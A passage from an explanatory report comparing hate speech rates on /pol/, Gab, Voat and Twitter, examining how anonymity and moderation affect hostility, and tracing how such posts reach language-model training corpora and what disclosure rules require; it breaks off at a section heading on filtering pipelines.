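Nobody has measured the classifier's error rates on /pol/, and any estimate of the true rate depends heavily on them. If the classifier found 60% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, the true rate would be about 14%. If it found only 40% because of coded language, with the same 3% wrongly flagged, the true rate would be about 22%. If it found 60% but wrongly flagged 8% of harmless posts, the true rate would be only about 6%. The sample is also small for such a busy board. At the 2016 to 2019 pace, users wrote that many posts in less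 than five days, so a single news event could have affected the result.

Human readers have found more hate speech. Coders judged that it appeared in 24% of 6,000 comments from April 2019, with 2,000 each from 4chan's /pol/, a board of the same name on the more extreme imageboard 8chan, and r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum on Reddit. They counted implicit hate, such as a negative stereotype expressed in ordinary words, which a word list cannot find. They also counted insults about people's political views, which many definitions leave out. The 24% is an average for the three forums, not an estimate for /pol/ alone. April 2019 was also an unusual month. It came just after a far-right terrorist's killing of 51 people at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and ended with an attack on a synagogue near San Diego.

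The nearest equivalent for Twitter comes from Tonneau and colleagues, who found that about 0.7% of tweets in a random sample from 21 September 2022 were hateful. That is less than a thirtieth of 24%. The ratio is not a fair measure of the gap, because the definitions and years differ and political forums naturally contain more political hostility than a random sample of tweets. But both figures are based on human judgement, and the difference is large enough to suggest that counting slurs understates the gap in hate speech.

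The table groups the main measurements by method, because rates from different methods or cut-offs are not comparable.

| Platform and sample | Dates | Method | Share of posts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /pol/, 8.3 million posts | June–Sept 2016 | Word list | 12% | Hine and colleagues |
| /int/, 1.4 million posts | Aug–Sept 2016 | Word list | 7.3% | Hine and colleagues |
| /sp/, 1.2 million posts | Aug–Sept 2016 | Word list | 6.3% | Hine and colleagues |
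| Twitter, 60 million tweets | Sept–Oct 2016 | Word list | 2.2% | Hine and colleagues |
| Gab, 22.1 million posts | Aug 2016–Jan 2018 | Word list | 5.4% | Zannettou and colleagues |
| /pol/, 134.5 million posts | June 2016–Nov 2019 | Perspective toxicity above 0.5 | 37% | Papasavva and colleagues |
| Voat, general discussion, 358,000 posts | May–Oct 2020 | Perspective toxicity above 0.5 | 39.9% | Papasavva and colleagues |
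| Voat, QAnon group, 152,000 posts | May–Oct 2020 | Perspective toxicity above 0.5 | 23.3% | Papasavva and colleagues |
| Gab, 14.6 million comments | Aug 2016–Oct 2018 | Perspective toxicity above 0.6 | 13% | Avalle and colleagues |
| Voat, three topics, 3.5 million comments | 2013–2020 | Perspective toxicity above 0.6 | 10–19% | Avalle and colleagues |
| Twitter, three topics, 68.6 million comments | 2010–Jan 2023 | Perspective toxicity above 0.6 | 7–8% | Avalle and colleagues |
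| Facebook, three topics, 365 million comments | 2009–2017 | Perspective toxicity above 0.6 | 4–6% | Avalle and colleagues |
| Reddit, five topics, 1.9 million comments | 2018–2022 | Perspective toxicity above 0.6 | 1–9% | Avalle and colleagues |
| YouTube, three topics, 24 million comments | 2006–2022 | Perspective toxicity above 0.6 | 4–7% | Avalle and colleagues |
| Gab, 983,000 categorised posts | Up to Aug 2017 | Perspective toxicity of 0.7 or higher | 8.6% | Lima and colleagues |
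| /pol/, 477,000 posts | From May 2024 | Hate speech classifier | 11.2% | Bermudez-Villalva and colleagues |

### Twitter after its change of owner

None of the Twitter figures is a good guide to X today. The word-list rate dates from 2016, and Tonneau and colleagues sampled tweets from a month before Musk's purchase. Avalle and colleagues included some comments posted after the purchase, but their three Twitter datasets end between November 2022 and January 2023. They report a single rate for each dataset, and the longest goes back to 2010, so any change after the purchase would barely affect the result.

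Hate words would have to be more than five times as common on X as they were on Twitter in 2016 to match that year's rate on /pol/. If they were twice as common, the rate on /pol/ would still be 2.7 times the rate on X, but Gab's would be only about 1.2 times as high. The claim that Gab carries more hate than X is therefore much less secure than the same claim about /pol/. Gab and /pol/ may have changed as well. Truth Social, the network that Donald Trump's company launched in 2022, is in none of these datasets.

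### Gab before the Pittsburgh attack

Antisemitic language on Gab changed during the site's first two years. McIlroy-Young and Anderson (2019), in *From "Welcome New Gabbers" to the Pittsburgh Synagogue Shooting*, collected 30.5 million posts, about half of them reposts, from August 2016 to 28 October 2018. They tracked how often each antisemitic term on a list from Hatebase appeared. The most common was "globalist", which has an antisemitic history but is also used neutrally. Its use stayed fairly steady, while use of the next most common term, an unambiguous slur for Jews, rose sharply after July 2017.

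Gab was growing quickly at the time, so new users may have brought the slur with them, or existing users may have begun to use it more. McIlroy-Young and Anderson did not follow individual accounts over time, so they could not tell these explanations apart. They also picked out the most common new three-word phrase of each month. The early ones were mostly greetings and advice to newcomers, and French and German phrases appeared in the summer of 2017. By early 2018 the phrases were mainly political, and some came from QAnon posts.

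Over the whole period, the slur made up about one in every 17,500 words on Gab. That is about 850 times its frequency in a large collection of web pages from 2006.

On 27 October 2018, a Gab user killed 11 people and injured seven at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh. It was the deadliest attack on Jews in American history. The attacker had been active on Gab for about a year, had mentioned the synagogue in his posts, and announced his intention on the site moments before the attack.

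McIlroy-Young and Anderson compared his earlier posts with those of 73,475 active users. He was unremarkable in how much he posted, how many followers he had and how often others reposted him. But when the researchers ranked users by the share of their posts that contained antisemitic terms, he came 610th, within the top 1%. Anyone using this measure to look for a future attacker would have had to investigate more than 600 people to reach him. The researchers concluded that he might have been hard to identify as a threat in advance.

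Gab then lost its payment provider and other services, and the site was offline for a week. McIlroy-Young and Anderson had already collected 95% of the network, and they finished within a day of the site's return. Their data end the day after the attack, and the Gab comments that Avalle and colleagues used end a day later, so neither dataset can show whether the attack or the shutdown changed what people posted.

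### Rates and total volume

A high rate on a small platform can still mean few posts. In the summer of 2016, about 13,000 /pol/ posts a day contained a hate word. Hine and colleagues' 1% sample of tweets, which covered 18 days, implies about 330 million tweets a day, of which more than 7 million contained a hate word. Twitter therefore had over 500 times as many such posts as /pol/. Gab had a little over 2,000 such posts a day.

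These totals matter for reducing the amount of hate online, but the rate matters more for choosing text for a training corpus. At the rates in the table, about 120,000 of every million posts from /pol/ would contain a hate word, compared with about 54,000 from Gab and 22,000 from Twitter.

The number of toxic posts can also change while their rate stays the same. /pol/ averaged about 112,000 posts a day from 2016 to 2019, but Papasavva and colleagues counted 390,000 on the day of the 2016 US presidential election and 189,000 on the day of the Christchurch attack. Even at an average level of toxicity, election day would have produced more than three times the usual number of toxic posts. The board's daily average later fell from about 123,000 posts in 2017 to about 96,000 in the first ten months of 2019.

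Neither rates nor totals measure what people read, because a post that nobody opens counts as much as one that reaches thousands. Lima and colleagues found 29 people on Gab whom two American civil rights groups, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Anti-Defamation League, had listed as extremists. Their accounts had 6,160 followers on average, compared with 72 for all users, and had written about ten times as many posts. About 35% of Gab users followed at least one of them. Not everything these people posted was hateful, but their hateful posts could reach far more readers than a typical user's post.

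### Which groups the posts target

The three most common slurs on /pol/ in 2016 were those for Black people, gay men and people with intellectual disabilities. The slur for Black people appeared in more than 2% of all posts, or about 120 posts an hour, and the other two appeared in more than 1% each. All other slurs were much rarer.

Slurs don't fully show which groups users target, because users can also attack a group by its ordinary name. In the /pol/ posts from 2016 to 2019, "Jews" was among the five most common names and terms that the researchers' software picked out, ahead of "America" and "Europe". It appeared in 0.72% of posts. On Voat, the lower-case form "jews" alone appeared in 1.78% of general-discussion posts, more than the 1.21% that mentioned Trump, even though a presidential election was approaching. These counts include harmless posts, since mentioning Jews is not hateful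 in itself.

The word "jew" often appears in hostile contexts on Gab. McIlroy-Young and Anderson trained a program on Gab posts to find words that people use in similar ways. The closest matches for "jew" included several slurs and the word "parasite". A version trained on news articles gave mostly neutral matches, such as "jewish" and "rabbi".

The 2024 posts from /pol/ offer a fuller breakdown, because the classifier that Bermudez-Villalva and colleagues used assigned each hateful post to one category:

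| Category | Share of posts labelled hateful |
|---|---|
| Racism | 35.9% |
| Religion | 23.4% |
| Sexual orientation | 16.5% |
| Sexism | 12.0% |
| Other | 10.5% |
| Disability | 1.7% |

These categories overlap. In the researchers' lists of the most typical words for each category, slurs for Jews appear under both racism and religion, and "Arab" appears under religion although it refers to an ethnic group. The table therefore cannot show how much of the hate was antisemitic or anti-Muslim. A post that attacked Black women could count as racism or sexism, but not both.

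The figure for sexual orientation may be too high because one of the typical words in that category is a 4chan nickname for newcomers, which combines "new" with a homophobic slur. The word is demeaning to gay people, but users apply it to one another whatever their sexuality, often just to tell someone to learn the board's customs.

The figure for sexism may be too low if the people who labelled the classifier's training data treated sexist words as merely offensive, as those in Davidson and colleagues' study did. Disability accounts for only 1.7%, although a slur for people with intellectual disabilities was among the three most common on the board in 2016. Users often aim that slur at people without disabilities, so a word list counts many posts that a classifier may treat as ordinary insults.

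## What anonymity and disappearing threads do to the discussion

Posts on /pol/ are anonymous, and threads are automatically removed after a short time. Both features probably affect how people write on the board, and anonymity is a common explanation for aggression online. But two other 4chan boards with the same basic design have little more than half /pol/'s rate of hate words, and Gab, which has accounts and lasting posts, has more than twice Twitter's rate.

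### The life of a /pol/ thread

A new thread appears at the top of the catalogue, the board's list of live threads. Each reply "bumps" it back to the top until it reaches the bump limit of 300, and then it sinks until newer threads push it off the list. 4chan archives the thread for seven days, then permanently deletes it. Outside archives keep copies of many deleted threads.

Few threads reach the bump limit. Hine and colleagues counted the different people who posted in about 73,000 threads from August and September 2016. Threads that reached the limit had a median of 134 posters, and the others had a median of 5.

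Researchers could count people by their poster IDs, which 4chan generates from cookies and internet addresses and which last for a single thread. An ID makes it harder for one person to pose as several in the same argument, but readers can't use it to recognise anyone the next day.

The country flag on each post serves a similar purpose, since it makes it harder for users to pretend they are writing from a country in the news. By January 2020, users could replace their country flag with one of 23 "troll flags", such as "Pirate", "Communist" or "White Supremacist". The most popular was "Nazi", which Papasavva and colleagues found on 1.2 million posts, or just under 1% of their collection.

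Users who want others to recognise them across threads can enter a password, which 4chan turns into a code, called a tripcode, shown beside their name. Papasavva and colleagues' counts imply that only about 1.4% of /pol/ posts had a tripcode in the second half of 2016, and 0.4% in 2019. The person behind the QAnon posts reportedly used tripcodes to show that the posts came from the same author.

Posters are anonymous to one another but not to 4chan, which logs internet addresses and provides them in response to subpoenas.

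### The five-minute threads of /b/

The best-known figures on 4chan's anonymity and disappearing threads come from a study of /b/ rather than /pol/. /b/ is the "random" board, which has no set topic and was then the busiest on the site. For *4chan and /b/* (2011), Bernstein, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues collected 5,576,096 posts in 482,559 threads from the board over two weeks in the summer of 2010.

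The median thread lasted 3.9 minutes and spent five seconds on the board's first page. Thread lifetimes ranged from 28 seconds to 6.2 hours, with the longest thread consisting of a pagan answering questions about paganism. About 43% of threads got no reply. Just over 90% of posts appeared under the default name "Anonymous", compared with 18.6% on Slashdot, a technology news site that also allowed anonymous comments.

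Threads last much longer on /pol/ than on /b/. On any board, a thread's average life is roughly the number of places in the catalogue divided by the rate at which users start new threads. /b/ had 225 places and about 34,500 new threads a day, which gives an average of 9.4 minutes, close to the 9.1 minutes that Bernstein and colleagues measured. Users of /pol/ started about 2,900 threads a day in the summer of 2016, so with the same number of places, their threads would have lasted nearly two hours on average.

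/b/ was not mainly a place for political hatred either. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the opening posts of 598 threads from November 2010 by purpose. The largest group, 28%, set a theme for others to follow, such as pictures that had made people laugh. Another 19% shared a link or an image, and 10% asked for advice or recommendations, often about intimate matters. Racist, sexist and homophobic language was part of the board's style, but the researchers did not measure how common it was, so their study cannot show whether anonymity or disappearing threads increased it.

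### How the design might encourage hate

Psychologists use the term "online disinhibition" for people's tendency to say things online that they would hold back in person. Someone who posts a slur on /pol/ has no reputation to lose, and their ID will be different in the next thread. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the same freedom also helps people ask for relationship advice and try out jokes that may fall flat. They measured how many posts were anonymous, but the effect on what people wrote is their interpretation.

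4chan's lack of likes or votes may matter too, because it leaves replies as the only recognition a poster can get. Hine and colleagues suggest that this might encourage people to make their posts as inflammatory as possible. They found that 57% of /pol/ posts never got a direct reply. But the figure was 60% on the sports board, where hate words were about half as common, so a shortage of replies is not enough to produce hate.

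Replies were spread more unevenly on /pol/ than on the sports board, with a few posts attracting a great many. This could be because provocative posts draw more replies, but curiosity has the same effect. Users like to respond to flags they seldom see, and posts with a Chinese flag got nearly twice the average number of replies. Hine and colleagues did not report whether posts with hate words get more replies than other posts, which would be a more direct test of whether provocation draws replies.

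Likes can also reward provocation. Revealing Reality interviewed 23 social media users, including people who had posted abuse, for *Abuse and anonymity* (2022), a report commissioned by the British government. Some of the abusers posted shocking material for attention and got likes, shares and followers in return. This may be one reason a site like Gab can be hateful without 4chan's design.

Another proposed mechanism is time pressure. A thread that gets no replies soon disappears, so its author has a reason to provoke people immediately. Bernstein and colleagues propose that ephemerality makes people post more, because they have to keep a thread active to save it, but they say this still needs testing. It is a further conjecture that ephemerality also makes posts more hateful. Comparing posts from different times of day could help test this. Threads on /b/ lasted longest between 9 and 10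 in the morning, US Eastern time, and disappeared fastest between 5 and 7 in the evening. If time pressure encourages hate, the evening posts should be more hateful, although different people may also be online then.

Slang can take the place of a reputation on 4chan. Names and profiles are rare there, so people show that they belong by writing as regulars do. On /b/, they referred to newcomers, British users and many other groups by adding a homophobic slur to the end of a word, so the slur could be a sign of membership as well as an attack. They told people who got the style wrong to "lurk moar", meaning to read more before posting.

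Bernstein and colleagues observed the board for eight months, so their evidence that slang marks membership is fairly good. They did not estimate how many slurs people use to mark membership.

### Comparisons with other boards and sites

Anonymity alone cannot explain why hate words were much more common on /pol/ than on 4chan's international and sports boards, /int/ and /sp/. People on those boards are also anonymous by default, and their threads disappear in the same way. If anything, /pol/ users were slightly less anonymous, because /pol/ was the only board with poster IDs at the time, as far as Hine and colleagues knew.

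Time pressure might explain part of the difference, because /pol/ users start far more threads, which probably pushes old ones out sooner. All three boards also had much higher rates of hate words than Twitter. Their shared design may therefore encourage hate words across 4chan, though their shared slang may also contribute.

Gab has neither feature, yet its rate of hate speech is well above Twitter's. It is a weaker test of whether reputation matters, because having an account does not mean that other users know you. *Moving with the Times* (Arnold, Steer et al., 2020) analysed 19.1 million Gab posts from August 2016 to May 2018. On a typical day, 40% to 70% of the pairs of users who interacted had never done so before, so many people on Gab were talking to strangers, much as they would on /pol/.

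A small study of mostly Russian-language forums seems to contradict the anonymity explanation more directly. Potapova and Gordeev (2015), in *Determination of the Internet Anonymity Influence on the Level of Aggression*, counted obscene words in posts from three anonymous imageboards and from MDK, a group on the Russian social network VK where people post from named accounts. They left out common function words, such as "the" and "and", and calculated obscene words as a share of the rest:

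| Site | Posters | Obscene words |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan (English) | Anonymous | 3.55% |
| MDK on VK | Named accounts | 1.37% |
| 2ch | Anonymous | 0.81% |
| iichan | Anonymous, moderated | 0.01% |

The authors concluded that anonymity and aggression were unrelated, but called their results preliminary. The MDK sample had only 3,556 messages, many of them from a thread where people repeated the same words to ask for virtual gifts. iichan had a filter that blocked obscene words, so its low figure mostly reflects the filter. Language also complicates the comparison, because 4chan is in English and the other sites are in Russian.

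Obscenity is a poor measure of aggression. Potapova and Gordeev had a Russian speaker read 2,656 posts from 2ch, and fewer than half of those with obscene words were aggressive. They did not do this for the other sites, so they never compared aggression between anonymous and named posters. Their figures are a reason to doubt that anonymity always makes language cruder, but they are weak evidence about hate.

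### Anonymity and group norms

Experiments can separate the effect of anonymity from other differences between websites. In Zimmerman and Ybarra's *Online Aggression* (2016), people played a word game in groups, then wrote blog posts about it. Anonymous participants were more aggressive than identifiable ones, but the effect appeared to depend on how others behaved. In Zimmerman's 2012 account of the experiment, anonymous people were more aggressive when they had failed at the game and then seen others act aggressively.

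Older experiments on anonymity also produced mixed results. Psychologists had proposed that people in an anonymous crowd lose their sense of self and with it their self-control, an effect they called deindividuation. In 1969, Philip Zimbardo reported that female students gave longer electric shocks when they wore hoods and oversized coats than when they wore name tags. But when he repeated the experiment with soldiers, the identifiable ones gave longer shocks. In a 1979 experiment, people dressed as nurses gave fewer shocks than people in Ku Klux Klan robes.

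These results led to a rival theory, the social identity model of deindividuation effects. According to this model, anonymous people in a group think of themselves less as individuals and more as members, and follow the group's norms more closely. Anonymity could then make a group either friendlier or more hostile, depending on its norms.

Huang and Li (2016), in *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts*, combined the results of 13 articles and found an average correlation of 0.16 between anonymity and conformity. The correlation was 0.22 when participants knew of a rival group and 0.10 when they did not. These effects are small, since a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in behaviour. But many of the experiments involved short discussions among strangers, so the effect could be larger or smaller among people who have used a forum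 for years.

This theory fits the differences between the 4chan boards better than the idea that anonymity simply removes restraint, because anonymous users follow the customs of the board they are on, whether it is a sports board or /pol/.

Other research links anonymity to aggression more generally, but doesn't show whether one causes the other. Ma and Zhang, in *Online Media Characteristics of Cyberbullying*, combined 97 studies with 248,316 participants. Of six factors, including exposure to violent content and time spent online, feeling anonymous had the strongest association with bullying others. Feeling anonymous may make people more willing to bully, or people who want to bully may hide their identity. Some abusers Revealing Reality interviewed had posted under their own names and became anonymous only after platforms banned them.

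Anonymity appeared to have a much larger effect in a recent Russian experiment. Mikhailova and Shilina (2026), in *The impact of anonymity on the linguistic behavior of young students on the Internet*, divided 179 students into two groups for online discussions. They classed 45% of messages as aggressive in the anonymous group and 18% in the group using real names. But on a questionnaire completed before the discussions, 68% of the anonymous group and only 35% of the other group had above-average aggression scores. Random assignment should have made the groups similar. Since they already differed, the difference in their messages may have little to do with anonymity.

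If anonymity mainly strengthens existing norms, something else must explain why the norms on /pol/ are so hostile. The topic is part of the explanation, because people argue about race, religion and immigration more on a political board than on a sports board. Toxicity on Reddit also varied widely by topic.

Moderation is also stricter on /int/ and /sp/. The threads that janitors removed from /int/ had a median of 5 posts, compared with about 20 on /pol/, so janitors on /int/ usually removed threads before a discussion had grown.

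But deleting posts probably doesn't account for the whole difference between the boards. If people on /int/ wrote hate words as often as people on /pol/, janitors would have to delete about one post in 20, each containing a hate word, to bring the rate down from 12% to 7.3%. This can't be ruled out, because Hine and colleagues did not count posts that janitors deleted individually. It seems more likely that light moderation also affects what users consider normal and who chooses to post.

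### The arrival of banned users

Banned users are another possible cause of hostility, especially on Gab, which welcomed them. Arnold and colleagues found a burst of new users around 18 December 2017, when Twitter suspended a number of white nationalists. Two leaders of the far-right British group Britain First joined Gab that day. But bans were only one source of newcomers, since the largest and most sustained increase after the launch came around the "Unite the Right" rally in August 2017, when the number of active users roughly doubled within a month. The researchers studied who interacted with whom, not what they wrote, so they could not say how much hate each group of newcomers brought.

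Users who move to a site after being banned elsewhere could raise its rate of hate because they were already more hateful than average, or because they became more hateful after moving. There is some evidence for the second explanation. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) compared users' messages before and after Reddit banned two of its forums. In one of them, the QAnon forum GreatAwakening, about 20% of a typical user's messages were toxic before the ban, compared with almost 40% on Voat afterward. Reddit's moderators may have removed some toxic messages before the researchers could count them. If the increase is real, it could come from Voat's looser rules, the influence of other users, or anger about the ban.

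Newcomers may also have affected groups unrelated to the banned forums. According to *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025), Voat's humour group became twice as toxic as its Reddit equivalent, while toxicity on Reddit stayed stable.

Moving to a fringe platform does not always make people more toxic. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) covers Gettr, a social network popular with the American far right. People who used both Gettr and Twitter were more toxic on Twitter, where they could abuse political opponents. On Gettr they met fewer people to argue with. Users whom Twitter had banned were five times as active on Gettr as people who still had both accounts. A small number of banned users could therefore write a large share of a fringe platform's posts.

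Bans can also make a community smaller. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) followed two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, to the websites they set up after Reddit acted against them. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers than before. Signs of toxicity and radicalisation increased among r/The_Donald users, but not among r/Incels users. A dataset collected from the new Trump forum would have been smaller than one from the original subreddit, but its posts would have been more hostile on average.

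Researchers can't easily check whether users banned from other sites move to /pol/. They can look for the same username on Reddit and Voat, but most people on /pol/ don't have one. Posts about a ban don't show who moved either, because people who talk about leaving a site may never go, as *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) points out. It is unclear how much of the hate on /pol/ comes from banned users.

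### Raids on YouTube

Some of the hostility on /pol/ spreads to other sites through raids. A raid on YouTube typically starts when a user posts a link to a video with the words "you know what to do". Users who leave abusive comments on the video may return to the thread with screenshots of the reaction. 4chan's rules forbid openly asking for a raid, so a program that searched for explicit requests would miss many raids.

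Hine and colleagues studied the timing of comments on 19,568 YouTube videos that users had linked to in 10,809 /pol/ threads. Because some threads last much longer than others, they measured time in thread lifetimes, with 0 as the moment someone posted the link and 1 as the last post in the thread. They included YouTube comments from 10 lifetimes before the link to 10 lifetimes after it.

For 14% of the videos, commenting peaked while the thread that linked to the video was active. If the peaks had been spread evenly over the period studied, which was 20 times as long as the thread's lifetime, only 5% would have fallen in that time. But people often link to a video when it is new or in the news, which is also when it gets the most comments, so a peak does not prove that there was a raid.

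The researchers then tested whether the posts and comments were synchronised. They calculated the time between every /pol/ post and every YouTube comment, and found the most common gap. For example, if posts appear in a thread at minutes 0, 10 and 25, and comments appear on the video at minutes 2, 12 and 27, a gap of two minutes occurs in three of the nine pairs, and every other gap occurs once. If the most common gap is close to zero, this suggests that the same people are active in both places, or that two groups are reacting to each other.

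Videos tended to receive more comments with hate words while the thread was active when the gap was closer to zero. Videos whose comments contained more hate words during the thread than before it were significantly more synchronised with /pol/ than other videos.

Hine and colleagues also compared the accounts commenting on different YouTube videos, since people who take part in several raids may use the same account each time. Videos that shared many commenters with at least one other video tended to be closely synchronised with their /pol/ threads.

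A news event could produce some of these patterns without a raid, by drawing the same angry people to several videos while /pol/ discussed them. That would not easily explain why hate words became more common after someone posted the link, unless the event prompted both the link and the hostility. The researchers concluded that raids were taking place, but they did not claim they could tell whether /pol/ had raided any particular video.

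They also did not measure how often a call for a raid succeeds. On /b/ in 2010, about 7% of opening posts asked people to take action, such as harassing another website, and regulars often replied that the board was "not your personal army". When a raid succeeds, the abusive comments can stay on YouTube long after 4chan has deleted the thread.

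## How fringe posts reach training data, and what filters remove

4chan deletes /pol/ threads after about a week, but their text can still reach a language model through web crawls, archives of deleted threads, research datasets, and reposts on larger sites. Developers' filters remove some hateful text, but they also remove harmless text by and about minorities and often miss hate written in ordinary words.

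### Routes into a corpus

Many pretraining corpora start with Common Crawl, a collection of more than 250 billion web pages dating back to 2007. A program visits sites to collect pages, and a new snapshot comes out about once a month. The program has to reach a /pol/ thread before 4chan deletes it, but it has much longer to collect Gab posts, which stay up unless someone removes them.

Outside archives such as 4plebs keep threads that 4chan has deleted and display them as web pages, so a crawler could collect a thread from 2016 many years later. These archives are built for reading rather than bulk downloads, which inconveniences researchers but makes little difference to a crawler.

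Research datasets offer the same text in bulk and in a tidy format. Papasavva and colleagues describe a Gab dataset with 37 million posts, 24.5 million comments and 819,000 user profiles, along with lists of friends and followers. *ExtremeBB* (2021), a database of extremist forums, includes 10.5 million posts from Kiwi Farms. Researchers usually publish such collections so that others can study hate or train classifiers to detect it, but a developer can train a language model on any that are openly available.

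Reposts are the hardest route to trace. *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations* (2024) studied eight Reddit communities, including r/4chan, chosen partly because their users accept profanity. The researchers had to extract some of the text from images. A crawler that collects only text would miss a screenshot of a /pol/ post but pick up the comments beneath it.

The same post can enter training data by several routes. More than half of the documents in popular corpora have at least one duplicate, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Developers usually try to remove duplicates, but a program that looks for exact matches can miss a copy that another site has formatted differently.

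### How researchers made /pol/ posts permanent

The /pol/ dataset that Papasavva and colleagues scored with Perspective was the largest public one when it was released in 2020. They began collecting it in June 2016. Every five minutes, their program downloaded the board's catalogue of live threads and compared it with earlier versions. When a thread was no longer live, the program fetched a full copy from 4chan's archive before the site deleted it.

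By 1 November 2019, the dataset contained more than 3.3 million threads and 134.5 million posts. It is missing 22 days of posts because of technical failures, including more than a week in December 2016 and another in July 2019.

Each record includes the post's text, time and flag, and any name or tripcode. About 95% also have the poster ID, which the program copied from the live pages because 4chan did not always supply it for archived threads. The dataset leaves out the images but keeps their file names from the poster's device and a digital fingerprint that anyone can use to look for the image on 4plebs. Anyone can download the whole dataset for free. Earlier researchers had mostly shared their 4chan data only on request, or not at all.

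The dataset permanently keeps posts that people wrote on a site that would soon delete them. The researchers did not ask for consent, which would have been almost impossible to get from anonymous posters. The posts were already public, and the researchers say collecting and releasing them did not break the terms of 4chan's data service. They did not try to identify anyone, but acknowledged that links from 4chan to other services could help someone do so.

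People who never used the board may face a greater risk. Users sometimes "dox" people by publishing private details such as a home address or phone number, often to encourage harassment. Papasavva and colleagues mention an earlier study that searched 282,000 posts from /pol/ and /b/ for doxing. The details disappear from 4chan when the thread does, but they remain in a dataset, and the victim may never find out. Papasavva and colleagues' ethics statement discusses the risk of identifying posters, but not the risk to people whose details others have posted. Even if the researchers removed a victim's details now, they could not recall the copies others have downloaded.

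### What audits found in older corpora

OpenAI built the training corpus for GPT-2, its 2019 language model, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Other developers made an open imitation called OpenWebText, using links from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. Each corpus has about 8 million documents. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) traced the links in OpenWebText back to the Reddit communities, or subreddits, where users had shared them. At least 212,000 documents, or about 3%, came from links on subreddits that Reddit had either banned or quarantined by restricting access.

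OpenAI's corpus did not come with a list of links, so the researchers could trace only the documents that also appeared in OpenWebText, at least 2.3 million in total. Users of banned or quarantined subreddits had shared at least 63,000 of these, including about 40,000 from r/The_Donald and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights.

These documents are the pages that users linked to, not their own posts, so an ordinary news report counts if someone shared it on r/The_Donald. But documents from these subreddits were substantially more toxic than the rest. In the full corpora, 2.1% of OpenWebText documents had a Perspective toxicity score of at least 0.5, compared with 4.3% of OpenAI's, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive subreddits.

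Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, searched for hate speech in a random 1% of the files from Common Crawl's November and December 2020 snapshot. After filtering by language, they had 5.8 million pages, which they checked with a list of terms from Hatebase and two classifiers, HateSonar and DELIMIT. Because 17.8% of pages contained at least one term from the list, they counted a page under the list only if it contained at least three.

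They also tested a common way of removing low-quality text. A developer trains a small model on Wikipedia and measures its perplexity on each web page, meaning how badly it predicts the text. Pages with low perplexity resemble Wikipedia, and developers often treat them as high quality. Luccioni and Viviano divided the pages into three equal groups by perplexity:

| Method | All pages | Most like Wikipedia | Least like Wikipedia |
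|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more hate terms | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% |
| HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% |
| Ten or more sexual terms | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% |

The quality filter worked well against pages full of sexual terms but did little against hate speech. A racist essay can be grammatical, and a model trained on Wikipedia may predict it easily.

The three estimates of hate speech are similar but may still be inaccurate. The methods often flagged different pages, and many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornographic ones that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. Because the estimated rates are so low, false alarms could account for much of the total. Luccioni and Viviano did not measure the methods' error rates on web pages or report how many of the flagged pages came from fringe platforms.

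In 2023, The Washington Post examined C4, a corpus that Google researchers made by filtering Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Two of the newspaper's journalists describe the work in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*. They started with the 1,000 largest sites, but these supplied only 8% of the text, so they obtained the full list of 15.7 million domains. They used an analytics firm's data to help sort about two-thirds of the domains into categories.

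The journalists found many domain names that contained slurs or obscenities, although the developers had filtered the corpus to remove offensive text. A search for "swastika" returned 72,000 mentions, in at most one of every 5,000 documents. That count would include history articles and pages about the symbol's use in Asian religions. The newspaper also published a tool for checking whether a particular site was in C4.

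Some developers chose their sources by hand. Those who built the Pile, a 2020 corpus of 22 sources, left out some they had considered because the content was too toxic or explicit, according to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023).

### What developers disclose in 2025 and 2026

These audits cover text that is now more than five years old, and researchers cannot repeat them on the leading commercial models because their developers keep the training data private. New laws require some disclosure. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) tells them what to include:

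- They must name the large public datasets they used.
- They must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000.
- They must describe how they removed illegal content.

Companies do not have to list individual works or reveal how much of the data came from each source. If a company breaks the rules, the EU can fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

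Even a complete summary might not mention a fringe platform. The list of domains covers sites that the developer scraped or had others scrape for it, so if text from a 4chan archive came from Common Crawl, the summary might name only Common Crawl. The section on illegal content also doesn't cover legal hate speech.

In practice, the summaries have been vague or missing. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the rules took effect and Google released Gemini 3 that November, both with only very brief descriptions of the training data.

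Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they had used Common Crawl but didn't say which version, so outsiders could not look up the pages. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content, without saying whether it did.

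The group has since found 80 summaries and believes that 46 more are missing. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness, using the method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+. Some small developers of open models did much better. Pleias received an A+ for both, and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus received an A and an A+.

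California also has a disclosure law, but it requires only a "high-level summary". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in general terms, without details of specific datasets. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these documents how much text from Gab or /pol/, if any, a leading commercial model was trained on.

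### A filtering pipeline, step by step

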